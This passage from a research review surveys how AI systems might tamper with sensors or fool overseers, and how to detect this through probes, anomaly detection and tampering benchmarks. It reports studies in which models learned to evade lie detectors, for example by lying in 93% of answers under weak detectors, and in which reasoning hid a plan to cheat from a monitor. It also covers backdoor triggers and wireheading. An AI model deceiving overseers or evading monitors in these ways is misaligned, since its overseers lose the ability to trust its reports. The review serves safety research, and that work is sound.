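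He illustrates the mismatch with depression. Many psychologists think of it as a set of symptoms that reinforce one another, but people talk about it as a single hidden cause. Modeling five symptoms without a hidden cause may take ten links, one for each pair, but connecting each symptom to a hidden cause takes only five. People might therefore use the hidden variable because it is convenient, yet care about it as though it were a separate fact. An AI that could easily keep track of all ten links might have no variable for depression.

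Demski doesn't want the AI to try to convince people that depression has been cured, or to fall back on their cruder model and lose the benefit of its own. Wentworth suggests translating between the models, but Demski points out that there may be no good translation. He proposes that the AI use whichever model *people believe* best tracks the things they care about. A patient can think that a psychiatrist judges depression better than the patient does, even without understanding the psychiatrist's theory. The psychiatrist's estimate should correlate with the truth. If it only had to correlate with the patient's own estimate, an AI could achieve that by fooling the patient.

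This explains how a person could endorse a model they don't understand, but it doesn't provide a test. People would presumably judge the AI by its record, which they know only through observations. If developers selected systems for earning people's trust, they would again be rewarding systems for looking reliable.

Commenters questioned whether the problem is as deep as the ghost example suggests, since nobody has to please ghosts that don't exist, and most of a person's values don't involve ghosts anyway. Demski answers with a harder case, in which people justify honesty, diligence and not murdering relatives by the wishes of their ancestors' ghosts. Someone who lost that belief might not trust their own reaction and would want help thinking it through. One commenter replied that such a mind is possible but contrived. Another denied that people have a single set of true values for an AI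 to find, and said we can at most ask it to model people in a way we find acceptable. That is a fair criticism of treating $u$ as an exact target, but an assistant still needs a variable for fairly definite questions, such as whether an elderly woman is in pain.

For an objective about her wellbeing to work, the world model has to represent her wellbeing, someone has to find that representation, and the objective has to still refer to her wellbeing after engineers retrain or replace the model. Each of these requirements can fail separately.

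### Whether a predictor represents the state

Training rewards a predictor for representing her wellbeing only if her wellbeing affects later observations, and even then the reward may be small. Suppose that fainting and sleeping are equally likely and look the same on camera except in one frame out of 10,000. A model that treats them as one condition loses at most one bit of accuracy in that frame, or 0.0001 bits per frame on average.

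Some networks appear to represent a state that their inputs don't directly show. Researchers have trained models on transcripts of Othello games, which list the moves but don't show the board, and probes can recover the board from the models' internal activity. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) cites researchers who argue that these board representations causally influence the model's output, and others who report similar findings for chess. But it also cites work that found the Othello model's representation of the board to be fragmented.

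Accurate predictions are weak evidence of such a representation. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect-4 in which two players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. A move is legal if the column has room. With 1,000 rows, a program that ignores the board and picks columns at random predicts a legal move in more than 99% of states. Two different boards can allow the same short sequences of moves, so it may take a long sequence to distinguish them.

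Vafa and colleagues therefore tested whether models respond consistently to longer sequences. Their main experiment used taxi journeys in Manhattan, converted into directions such as "east, north" on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the next turn. One training set contained the shortest route for each journey, another the shortest routes after street lengths were randomly altered, and a third random walks.

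They then compared pairs of routes. If two routes lead to the same intersection with the same destination, a model with a coherent map should allow the same continuations after both. If the routes lead to different states, the model should identify the continuations that are possible from only one of them. The researchers also forced some models off course by replacing one turn in ten, on average, with another legal turn.

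| Share of cases | Shortest routes | Altered street lengths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Probe finds the current intersection | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Consistent after routes to the same state | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Recognises continuations that separate two states | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Completes a valid route despite detours | 0.08 | 0.03 | 1.00 |

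The figures for legal turns are rounded, since no model was perfect. Without detours, 97% of the first model's routes were the true shortest paths. But when Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from the random-walk model's directions, the map contained streets that ran in impossible directions and would have needed flyovers. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, they added errors to correct routes at the same rate, and the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

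In the model trained on shortest routes, a probe could usually find the current intersection even though the model rarely treated two routes to that intersection alike. A readout of the present state might therefore be correct even when the model's forecasts from that state are unreliable. A state-based planner needs both an accurate readout and reliable forecasts. Such a planner also tends to consider unusual plans, which may affect a world model much as the detours affected these navigators.

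More varied training data seems to help. The random-walk model handled detours far better, and the pattern was the same in Othello, where a model trained on artificial games passed the consistency tests. A model trained on championship games did poorly on them and failed as soon as the researchers forced it off course. The older tests had shown little difference between the two Othello models.

Vafa and colleagues also gave language models puzzles about where three people sit. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle, but it scored only 0.21 for consistency after two sets of clues that left the same arrangements open. The highest consistency score among eight models was 0.53. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, so these scores are a poor guide to current systems.

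*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) later tested what a model relies on when it has to learn something new from little data. The researchers trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on planets' positions in ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of new orbits explained more than 99.99% of the variation. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet and searched for a formula that described its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none of which resembled Newton's law. The same procedure recovered the correct law from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

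In Othello, these models seemed to retain mainly what they needed for the next move. One model trained to reproduce the whole board often produced a wrong board with the right set of legal moves. Every type of network tested was more likely to confuse two different boards if the same moves were legal on both. A camera predictor that worked this way would tend to confuse conditions of the resident that lead to the same next picture, such as her being well and her being ill while the camera shows a convincing replay.

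This evidence is too limited to conclude that predictors don't represent the world. Most of these models were small and learned from a single kind of data, while a household assistant could also learn from conversations, medical records and the resident's appetite the next day. The 2024 consistency scores also depend on a probability cut-off for counting a continuation as one the model allows. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* criticises such cut-offs as sensitive and proposes a test with adversarial sequences that doesn't need them. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026), a position paper, still extends the basic warning to planners. It cites the 2024 study as evidence that good next-step predictions can mislead, and suggests that decisions may depend more on how a model groups states than on the pixels it predicts.

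### Locating the variable

Even if the model represents the resident's wellbeing, a probe that agrees with people's labels might instead have found what people would believe about it, as with the two readouts for the SmartVault. Vafa and colleagues (2025) add that when several descriptions of the state can be decoded from a network, a probe cannot show which one the network uses. Probe results also depend on how the researcher describes the state. For an Othello board, labelling each piece by its colour gives different results from labelling it by whether it belongs to the player whose turn it is.

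One commenter on Wentworth's post argued that if an advanced AI understands English, people can identify the variable by describing it in a sentence, and that making the AI care about it is a separate problem. Wentworth replied that a variable can exist in the AI's model without people knowing how to make an objective refer to it. He imagined training an AI to maximize how often he presses a button, then promising to press it if the AI designed a fusion power generator. The AI might know exactly what he meant and still deliver a design with side effects that he wouldn't notice until after pressing the button.

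Another commenter later argued that language models had largely settled the matter, since a robot running on one will pass the butter when asked. Their success does make it likely that such models contain many human concepts. But "understanding what people mean" can mean either knowing which things in the world a person's words refer to or predicting how the person will react to what the AI does. Either ability is enough for passing the butter. They give different results when the person is mistaken about what happened, and those are the cases that matter for sensor tampering.

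Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one model's variable is guaranteed to be a function of another's. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, whose models make the same predictions about two observables, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each agent has a latent variable that explains everything the two observables have in common, so that $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent once its value is known. Alice's latent variable $\Lambda$ is *natural* if either observable is also enough to determine it:

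$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

In a gas at equilibrium, for example, you can work out the temperature from either of two distant regions, and once you know it, you can learn nothing more about one region from the details of the other.

If Alice's variable is natural, Bob's must determine it, because both observables carry the information in Alice's variable and anything they share has to pass through Bob's. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only natural variables have this guarantee. Bob could use $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his latent variable, so Alice can be sure of a translation only if $X_1$ and $X_2$ each determine her variable.

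If Alice is a person and Bob is an AI, the theorem gives a condition under which the AI's model must contain what the person cares about. Wellbeing probably meets this condition only roughly. The theorem tolerates small errors, measured by the uncertainty that remains after seeing one observable. Before the camera's verdict, the resident is well with probability 0.90 under honest care, or about 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The verdict leaves about 0.26 bits on average, whereas a natural variable would leave none. Better sensors would reduce that figure, but a replayed verdict removes no uncertainty, so the guarantee is weakest when the assistant has tampered with the camera.

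Natural variables also don't always exist, and where one does, the theorem proves that a translation exists but doesn't provide it. Wentworth and Lorell are still optimistic about how often concepts converge in practice. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, and researchers have successfully combined parts of different neural networks. These observations suggest that a search for shared concepts will often succeed, though they are weaker evidence that it will succeed for a concept such as "well even though the camera can't tell".

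### When engineers replace the model

An objective that refers to the right variable in a learned model may stop doing so when the model changes. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an *ontological crisis*, where an ontology is the set of things a model treats as existing. De Blanc imagines an agent that learned classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If a quantum model replaces the classical one, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the agent has to work out what its goal now means. An agent whose goal refers only to its observations avoids the crisis, but de Blanc rejects that solution because the agent may manipulate the observations.

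His method translates the new model's states into the old model's states. Each model has a finite set of hidden states, a matrix $T^x$ of the probabilities of moving between them after action $x$, and a matrix $A$ of the probabilities of each observation in each state. A function $\phi$ maps each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one, and another, $\phi^{-1}$, maps roughly the other way. If $U$ is the old utility function, the new one is $U \circ \phi$, which gives each new state the average utility of the old states it maps to.

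A good translation should let either model stand in for the other. The agent could translate a new state into the old model, predict there what an action would do, and translate the result back. The answer should be close to the new model's own prediction, and the two models should also predict similar observations. De Blanc therefore looks for the functions that minimize

$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1} T_0^x \phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 \phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi\, T_1^x \phi^{-1}) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 \phi^{-1})$$

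where the subscripts 0 and 1 stand for the old and new models, and $D$ measures how far apart their probability distributions are.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and then discovers that there are five. The agent can move left or right and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. The table shows the best translation from ten runs of a simple search. The last column, which is not in de Blanc's paper, applies the same translation to a different goal.

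| New square | Old square | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was the old third square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent's original goal is still to stand at the right end. The other goal, to stand on the old third square, was already ambiguous because that square was both two steps from the left end and one step from the right end, and in the longer corridor those are different squares. The translation favors the square one step from the right end because of the structure of the two models, regardless of what the designers intended.

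The method has a more serious weakness for an agent that can tamper with its sensors. Suppose the care assistant's old model has two states, "well" and "unwell", and a camera that always reports them correctly. The new model adds a third state, in which the resident is unwell but the camera replays old footage and reads "well". Each state persists whatever the assistant does. The old model predicts a "well" reading only in its "well" state, so the best translation maps the third state to "well" and gives it full utility. The original objective referred to the resident, but the translated objective would reward deceiving the camera, because the translation matched the states partly by their observations.

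De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. He also suggests translating the utility function in advance into every model the agent might come to believe.

Vanessa Kosoy, who studied rewards that an agent can't perceive, proposes something similar in a review of Wentworth's post. The designers start with a coarse model that defines the reward and leaves much about the world open. Every more detailed hypothesis the agent considers must include a map $\iota$ from its states to the coarse ones, and a state $s$ has the reward $r(\iota(s))$. The coarse model might include only a resident who is well or unwell and certain things that can change this. A hypothesis in which the video is a replay would have to specify whether the resident is well, so the assistant wouldn't need to guess a translation after discovering that replays are possible.

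The drawback is that the agent can never give up the coarse model. If the designers had built ghosts into it, the agent would have to keep interpreting the world in terms of ghosts. Kosoy also leaves open what the agent can learn when two hypotheses predict the same observations but differ on whether the resident is well.

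## Detecting good readings that have the wrong cause

Even if nobody can find the variable for the resident's wellbeing in a model, people may be able to tell whether a "well" reading came about in the usual way. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed this approach in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), a follow-up to its SmartVault work. The camera normally shows a diamond because there is a diamond in front of it. If developers can identify the process inside the predictor that normally produces its forecast of a diamond on camera, they can check whether the same process produced a new forecast.

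### The normal explanation

The developers begin with a trusted set of cases in which the diamond appears to stay in the vault and actually stays there. In these cases the predictor forecasts a very specific pattern: millions of pixels form a diamond, the views from several camera angles are consistent, and the diamond hardly changes over time. The developers look for an explanation $\pi$ of how the predictor's weights produce this pattern. If the predictor models physics, the explanation might be that the diamond's atoms form a stable arrangement, so light reflects off them the same way in each frame.

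Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a convincing fake between two frames. The footage looks the same, but the explanation fails because no stable arrangement of atoms produced both frames. It would fail even if the fake copied the diamond atom for atom. Normally the atoms stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them, but here a large disturbance happened to restore the same arrangement. If the robber tampers with the camera instead, the explanation fails because the camera no longer records light from the diamond.

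More formally, let $f(x)$ be some property of the model's output on input $x$, such as whether it predicts that the diamond will appear safe. On the trusted set, $f$ varies around its mean $\mathbb{E}[f]$. For a new input $x^*$, ARC asks how much of the deviation $f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$ comes from the factors that explain the variation on the trusted set. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs instead. It might flag a resident in a new dress, even though the "well" reading may have its normal cause. It might also miss a replay of yesterday's footage, because the footage looks ordinary even though the reading now has a different cause.

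The proposal depends on a precise definition of "explanation", which ARC didn't have. ARC also thought there was a good chance that finding explanations for a large model's behaviour would be impossible.

### Gliders in the Game of Life

ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* illustrates what such an explanation could be. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that are alive or dead and change according to simple rules. A *glider* is a pattern of five live cells that moves one square diagonally every four steps. In the example, scientists cannot see the grid. They have only two sensors, A and B, which lie 25 cells apart on a diagonal and fire when their own cell is alive. Each sensor fires on 0.1% of steps. If the sensors were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.0001% of steps, but the scientists observe this on 0.01%. They suspect that something travels from A to B,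 and they call it a glider without knowing what it looks like.

The scientists train a generative model that reproduces the readings. Suppose the model fills a grid at random, with 10% of the cells alive, and then runs the rules for 1,000 steps. An explanation of the A–B pattern is then an argument, built from parts of this computation, about how often the pattern should occur. The simplest argument treats every cell as independent and predicts no connection between the sensors. A better argument adds a sequence of events: the five cells of a glider appear by chance, with a probability of about 0.004%, usually nothing is in the glider's way, and the rules carry it through A and then, 100 steps later, through B. This predicts a rate of about 0.004%, which is 40 times the rate for coincidences and within a factor of three of the true rate.

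To test a new A–B pattern, software checks whether those events happened in the model's simulation. If two separate gliders hit the two sensors at the right moments, the readings are the same but the explanation doesn't apply. In this example, the scientists could study the explanation and work out what a glider is. ARC wants an automatic test because nobody could do that with a model with trillions of parameters.

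### Why the test can accept tampering or reject honest results

A thorough explanation would also include rarer causes, such as coincidences or another pattern that happens to grow into both sensors, so a test that accepted any cause in the explanation would accept these too. ARC's solution is to set a threshold for how much of the correlation on the trusted set an explanation must account for, such as 99.9%. The test flags a new case if *any* explanation that reaches the threshold fails to cover it. If gliders produce 99.99% of the correlation, an explanation that includes only gliders reaches the threshold, so the test flags cases with other causes.

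This works only if the unwanted causes are rare enough in the trusted set. Under honest care, about 2.3% of the care assistant's "well" readings come from an unwell resident, for instance because she has fainted in her armchair and looks asleep. If people include these readings in the trusted set by mistake and set the threshold at 99%, every acceptable explanation must cover some of them. If the assistant later props her up in the same chair when she is unwell, the test may accept the resulting reading. A threshold of 97% would let an explanation leave out all the mistaken readings, but it could also leave out uncommon days on which she was well, and the test would then flag similar days in the future.

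The test can also reject a real glider. A glider gun is a structure that emits gliders one after another. The explanation includes the claim that gliders form by chance at the start, so the test would probably flag a glider from a gun. ARC considers this a potentially serious problem, because the scientists wanted to detect gliders and the test instead detects anything unusual. Similarly, a care assistant limited to familiar causes of wellbeing would have to avoid a new treatment that worked. ARC suggests looking for the *latest* common cause of the two readings, which would be the glider's passage rather than its origin, but it isn't sure that this can be made precise.

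Another difficulty is that the test could flag every case. Almost any new input has some feature that is rare in the trusted set. Someone could split the glider explanation into one part for inputs with that feature and one for inputs without it, then drop the first part. The remaining part still covers nearly all the trusted cases but not the new one. ARC hopes to prevent this by finding a single explanation and considering only its natural parts.

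### Four datasets with tampered measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) reports the first large test of related ideas. The researchers built four text datasets in which each example has several yes-or-no measurements of an outcome. In the *trusted set*, the measurements always match the outcome. In the larger *untrusted set*, sometimes all the measurements are positive even though the outcome didn't happen. The researchers call this a fake positive. If the measurements are all positive and the outcome did happen, they call it a real positive. The detection methods can use the text and the measurements but never the true outcomes in the untrusted set.

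In the first dataset, each example is a short Python program with a vault that contains a diamond. A "protector" and a "robber" both run code that may change the vault, and the program then prints the vault's greatest shine and hardness and a description of its contents. In one fake positive, the robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock, and the protector has overwritten the functions that report the shine and the contents.

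The researchers trained a language model to predict the measurements, then tried to turn it into a detector. Two simple baselines were to train a model on the trusted set alone, or to use the measurement predictor directly and hope that it was less confident about fakes. The other methods exploit the structure of the data:

- *Probing for evidence of tampering* trains a probe to recognise cases where the measurements disagree, since an incomplete attempt at tampering often fools one sensor and not another.
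- *Dirtiness probing* trains a probe to separate trusted positives from untrusted ones, on the assumption that fakes resemble the trusted cases least.
- *Probing after concept erasure* removes the direction in the model's internal activity that encodes "all measurements are positive", then trains a probe on the trusted set using whatever is left.
- *Exclusion fine-tuning* leaves out part of the untrusted set, chosen by its measurements, when training the model's overall verdict, so that the model has less reason to base that verdict on signs of tampering.

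Roger and colleagues scored each method by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen real positive gets a higher score than a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For an upper bound, they trained a detector on the true outcomes.

| Dataset | Measurements | How fakes arise | Best methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Three printed properties of the vault | Code replaces the diamond or alters the reports | Four methods beat the baselines |
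| Generated stories | Three checks by an auditor on a fictional AI's profits | The AI forges records or a bank's website | Evidence of tampering does best, but far from perfectly |
| Text properties | Three features of an edited text | Other edits add similar features | Evidence of tampering beats the baselines, but stays well below the bound |
| Function correctness | Results of software tests | A faulty function passes every test | No method beats the baselines |

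Roger and colleagues write in their discussion that some methods almost match the upper bound on the first two datasets, but in their detailed results they write that none comes close. The ranking of the methods is therefore more dependable than any claim about how close they come to the bound. On the stories, probes trained only on the trusted set did worse than chance, so they tended to rate fakes above real successes.

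The methods did best where failed tampering leaves traces, such as one measurement that disagrees with the others. The text and function datasets have no cases with strong evidence of this kind. Their measurements were also harder to predict. The model's AUROC for individual measurements was 0.97 on the diamond data but only 0.77 on the function data. A model that predicts the tests poorly may not represent whether the function is correct.

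The researchers, not an AI system, arranged the tampering in these datasets, and nothing in the experiments tried to evade the detectors. An agent that learned to tamper with either every sensor or none would leave fewer of the inconsistent cases that the most successful probe depends on.

### True answers inside models that give false ones

Researchers can also use a probe to look for the true answer directly. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues tested this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023). They trained eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions to answer correctly if the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic mistakes if it contained Bob. In the addition questions, for example, the models learned to accept Bob's sums as correct when the first digit was one too high.

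In Alice's prompts, the correct answer and the model's output are the same, so a probe trained there could learn to predict either one. This is the same ambiguity as the one between the direct translator and the human simulator. Bob's prompts separate the correct answer from the model's output. The researchers trained probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest, since in practice people can label only easy cases.

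A probe that had learned Bob's mistakes separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.53, while one trained on correct labels for Alice's questions reached 0.87. The best probe trained on Alice's easy questions reached 0.79 on Bob's hard ones, closing about 75% of the gap between those two scores. When the questions didn't get harder, the best probe closed 89% of the gap. The models therefore still represented the true answers while giving false ones.

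Probes on the middle layers of a network usually tracked the truth, while those on later layers sometimes tracked the model's output instead. Mallen and colleagues suggest using the earliest layer whose probe performs nearly as well as the best one on trusted questions. People can apply this rule without knowing the answers to the hard questions, but it relies on a pattern found in these particular models. The set-up was also favourable because the models had learned the facts from ordinary text before brief further training on Bob's mistakes. A model trained on people's mistaken judgements throughout might not represent the true answer in a form that a probe can detect so easily.

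Mallen and colleagues also built an anomaly detector. It records the probes' typical outputs across all layers on Alice's easy questions, then measures how much the outputs on a new case differ from them. The best versions distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Part of that success came from the names in the prompts. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, pointed out that a detector could do well just by noticing that a prompt didn't mention Alice. They replaced Alice and Bob with 16 "Alice-like" and 16 "Bob-like" names and tested the detectors on names that hadn't appeared in the trusted examples. This made detection harder on nearly every task they compared, often much harder.

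The results varied greatly by task. On addition, the average AUROC was 0.86 for Mistral 7B and 0.93 for Llama 3.1 8B. On questions about a text's sentiment, it was 0.49 and 0.53, close to guessing, although both models had learned to answer differently for the two groups of names. No detector worked on all models and tasks. Combining detectors may not help much either. Johnston and colleagues found correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 between the scores of some methods that use the model's internal activity, so if one of those methods misses a case, the others probably will too.

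Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, look for anomalies without reading a model's internal activity. They make many small random changes to the model's weights and record how each change affects the model's loss on a new input and on a set of trusted inputs. If the same mechanism handles both, the losses should rise and fall together. A low correlation suggests that some other mechanism produced the new output.

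They tested this mainly on *backdoors*, hidden behaviours trained into a model and set off by a particular trigger. In one test, a language model answered with hostility whenever a short biography indicated that the user was a software engineer. The new method detected this with an AUROC of 0.982, while the best of four methods based on internal activity reached 0.761. In another test, training had penalised any visible difference between the model's internal activity on triggered and ordinary inputs. The new method still separated the two kinds of input perfectly, while the best of the others reached 0.910. On image models, the new method did less well when the backdoor came from very few training examples. With 0.1% of the training data corrupted, it scored 0.63, where 0.5 means no protection and 1 is perfect. The best existing defence scored 0.59.

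These are the best detection results so far, but they may not carry over to tampered sensors. Keenan and colleagues argue that their method works because a backdoor has to use directions in the weights that hardly affect normal behaviour. A world model that predicts a staged scene would use much of the same knowledge it uses for unstaged ones, such as its knowledge of chairs, blankets and light. Its loss on the staged scene might therefore correlate well with its loss on unstaged ones. The method also needs examples for which people trust the mechanism as well as the output, though it performed almost as well when up to 5% of them were contaminated.

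Research on truth probes has produced mixed results too. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes trained on one task transfer poorly to others, because different tasks use unrelated directions in the model's internal activity. But *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple factual statements generally did better on a broad knowledge test than probes trained on that test itself. The choice of layer may explain some of the disagreement. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes on early layers were nearly perfect on simple statements but misclassified almost every negated statement, while probes on middle layers did well on both.

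How well a probe works also depends on the type of falsehood. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested probes on Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model. Probes trained on any of five kinds of truth worked on the other four but missed sycophantic lies, in which a model tells people what they want to hear. This gap is worrying if the goal is to detect systems that aim for approval. Probes trained on every kind at once did well on all of them, so the information was present in the model, but training such a probe requires labelled examples of the lies in question. The gap was smaller in models that had not yet been trained as chatbots, which suggests that this training changes how a model represents such lies.

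Most of these studies told the models what to say or trained them to say it. A harder test is whether a probe works on a model that deceives without instructions. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), probes trained on instructed lies detected uninstructed ones in one model but failed in another, whose reasoning and final answer diverged. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) had more success on a narrow task in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it, and recovered the word both by questioning the model and by examining its internal activity.

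### When the detector becomes part of the objective

A detector that works well on a fixed set of cases may fail once a system searches for cases that pass. Suppose again that one plan in a thousand is misleading and outscores every honest plan, and that a detector catches 95% of misleading plans, which the planner discards. One plan in 20,000 is then misleading and undetected. A planner that draws 1,000 candidates finds such a plan about 5% of the time, one that draws 10,000 finds one 39% of the time, and one that draws 100,000 almost always does. The detector lets the planner consider 20 times as many candidates at the same risk, but it doesn't remove the problem, because the planner now optimizes the detector's verdict as well as the predicted observation.

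Training can have the same effect, and Cundy and Gleave (2025) measured when it does in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. They created about 65,000 examples, each with background information for a chatbot, a user's question about it, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, a company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the chatbot's notes record that the company's app recommended unsuitable content to children. They used 5% of the examples to train a lie detector on a language model's internal activity. They then labelled the rest as a hurried judge with a lie detector might, scoring a truthful answer 1, an undetected lie 2 and a detected lie −1.

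If a system lies without regard to the detector, and the detector catches a share $t$ of lies, the average lie earns $2(1-t) - t = 2 - 3t$, which is less than the reward for honesty whenever $t$ is above one third. With a detector that caught 57% of lies, the average would be 0.29. Yet a model trained with such a detector lied in 93% of its answers. Almost all of these lies scored below the detector's threshold, so the model had learned to tell the kind of lie that the detector missed.

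That model learned through GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the model generates several answers to each question and receives a reward for each answer. This lets the model discover which lies succeed. Cundy and Gleave compared GRPO with DPO, which learns from a fixed collection of preferred and rejected answers.

| Training method | Lies the detector caught during labelling | Deceptive answers after training |
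|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, deception rose abruptly to more than 85% of answers once the detector caught less than about 70 to 75% of lies. With DPO, deception increased gradually and stayed below 25% for realistic detectors, probably because the model didn't generate and test its own lies during training.

The amount of deception also depended on the penalty for departing from an honest reference model. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought deception close to zero, while a weak one led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers. Under the weakest penalties, the model used nearly the same cautious phrases in every reply and filled in a few words from the context. The penalty mattered less when the detector caught about 90% of lies, because the model then had few successful lies to learn from.

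The honest models became honest because training had not found enough undetected lies, even though such a lie still received twice the reward of a truthful answer. A more accurate reward model, which could better predict which lies would escape detection, generally led to more deception. Larger models might also learn to evade a detector from fewer examples, although detectors tend to improve with model size too. Cundy and Gleave saw no clear trend with size across models with one to eight billion parameters.

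The detector always read the internal activity of the original model, so the trained model could evade it only through its choice of words. If the detector had read the trained model's activity, the model might also have learned to represent its lies differently, as happened with the obfuscated backdoor.

In other experiments, optimising against a detector sometimes reduced the bad behaviour and sometimes led the model to evade the detector. Cundy and Gleave cite work by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy by adding a sycophancy probe to the score used in best-of-N selection. They also cite Baker and colleagues, who penalised a model when its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. The model's reasoning then changed to avoid triggering the monitor. According to *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Gupta and Jenner (2025) found that monitors that read a model's activity token by token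 were highly vulnerable once training rewarded the model for evading them.

Cundy and Gleave recommend using a detector in training only if it catches more than 90% of lies, and combining it with a fixed set of answers and a strong penalty for departing from an honest model. They also advise keeping another monitor out of training. In their experiment, many undetected lies scored below the threshold but well above truthful answers, so a stricter threshold would have caught them but also raised more false alarms. If developers then trained the model further on those alarms, it could learn to avoid them too.

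## Removing the incentive to tamper

Training a system against a detector gives it an incentive to find tampering that the detector misses. Some researchers have therefore tried to design training so that tampering brings no advantage even when it goes undetected. Their methods still use training signals that come from observations, but change how the agent interprets a reward, which action the feedback applies to, how far ahead the agent is trained to optimize, or which experiences it learns from.

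### Reward as evidence about what people want

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent tries to get reward. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proposed that an agent should instead use reward to learn what people value. In the paper's model, the agent takes one action $a$, leading to a state $s$. A person with utility function $u^*$ sees the state and issues a reward equal to $u^*(s)$. The agent's sensor may alter this reward before the agent receives it as $r$. The agent doesn't know $u^*$, but it has a prior $C(u)$ over possible utility functions and a separate forecast $B(r \mid s)$ of the reward its sensor will report in each state.

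An agent that treats reward as evidence of what people want can still have an incentive to tamper with its sensor. Suppose a chess agent thinks there is a two-thirds chance that people want it to win and a one-third chance that they want it to lose. A loss is worth −1 in the first case and 1 in the second, and a neutral position is worth 0 in both. The agent could lose on purpose and set its sensor to report 1 whatever happens. Only the second utility function fits a reward of 1 after a loss, so the agent would become certain that people had wanted it to lose. It would then value the loss at 1, more than the neutral position. Everitt and Hutter prove that, without further constraints, an agent of this kind values every action exactly as a reward-seeking agent does.

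Their solution is to restrict the agent's choices. It may take an action only if, for every state the action might lead to and every possible reward,

$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$$

where $C(r \mid s)$ is the total prior probability of the utility functions that give state $s$ the value $r$. The left side is the agent's forecast of what its sensor will report, and the right side is its forecast of what people will think of the state. With the rigged sensor, the agent expects a reward of 1 for certain, but it believes there is only a one-third chance that a loss deserves one. The forecasts disagree, so the rule forbids the action.

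For any permitted action, the agent's expected later beliefs equal its present ones:

$$\sum_r B(r \mid s)\,C(u \mid s, r) = C(u)$$

The reward that actually arrives can still change its mind. Everitt and Hutter compare this to checking a fridge for milk. The decision to look shouldn't tell you whether there is any, but seeing the milk should. The value of a permitted action then simplifies to

$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s)$$

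which no longer contains the observed reward. A loss is now worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

Designers could drop the constraint and have the agent maximize this last formula directly. But if the agent took several actions in a row, it would foresee that later rewards would change $C(u)$ and therefore what it pursued. This would give it a reason to avoid learning. The constrained agent plans with the beliefs it will have after seeing the reward, so it has no such reason.

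The rule doesn't exclude every faulty sensor. If a state is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1, a sensor that swaps those two readings leaves the forecasts in agreement. The agent gains nothing by installing such a sensor, but if it installed one by accident, it would learn the opposite of the truth.

The method assumes that the two forecasts agree whenever the sensor is intact. Everitt and Hutter suggest working out $C(u)$ from the agent's reward forecasts in a few situations where designers are sure the sensor is unaltered. They tried this in a toy model with 20 states, made by combining five situations with four sensor conditions. With ten candidate utility functions, two well-chosen states were enough to recover the prior. The reward-seeking agent always chose a sensor stuck at the maximum. Under most settings, the constrained agent could choose only states with an intact sensor.

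That is a very small test, and the theory covers only one action followed by one reward. Everitt and Hutter leave open how to choose the candidate utility functions and what happens when the forecasts agree only approximately. A strict rule could forbid many useful actions if the forecasts were slightly off, though they did not measure a loss of performance. The formula also scores states that the agent's model predicts, so, like a belief-based reward, it needs a model that represents what people care about.

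### Learning about a state from somewhere else

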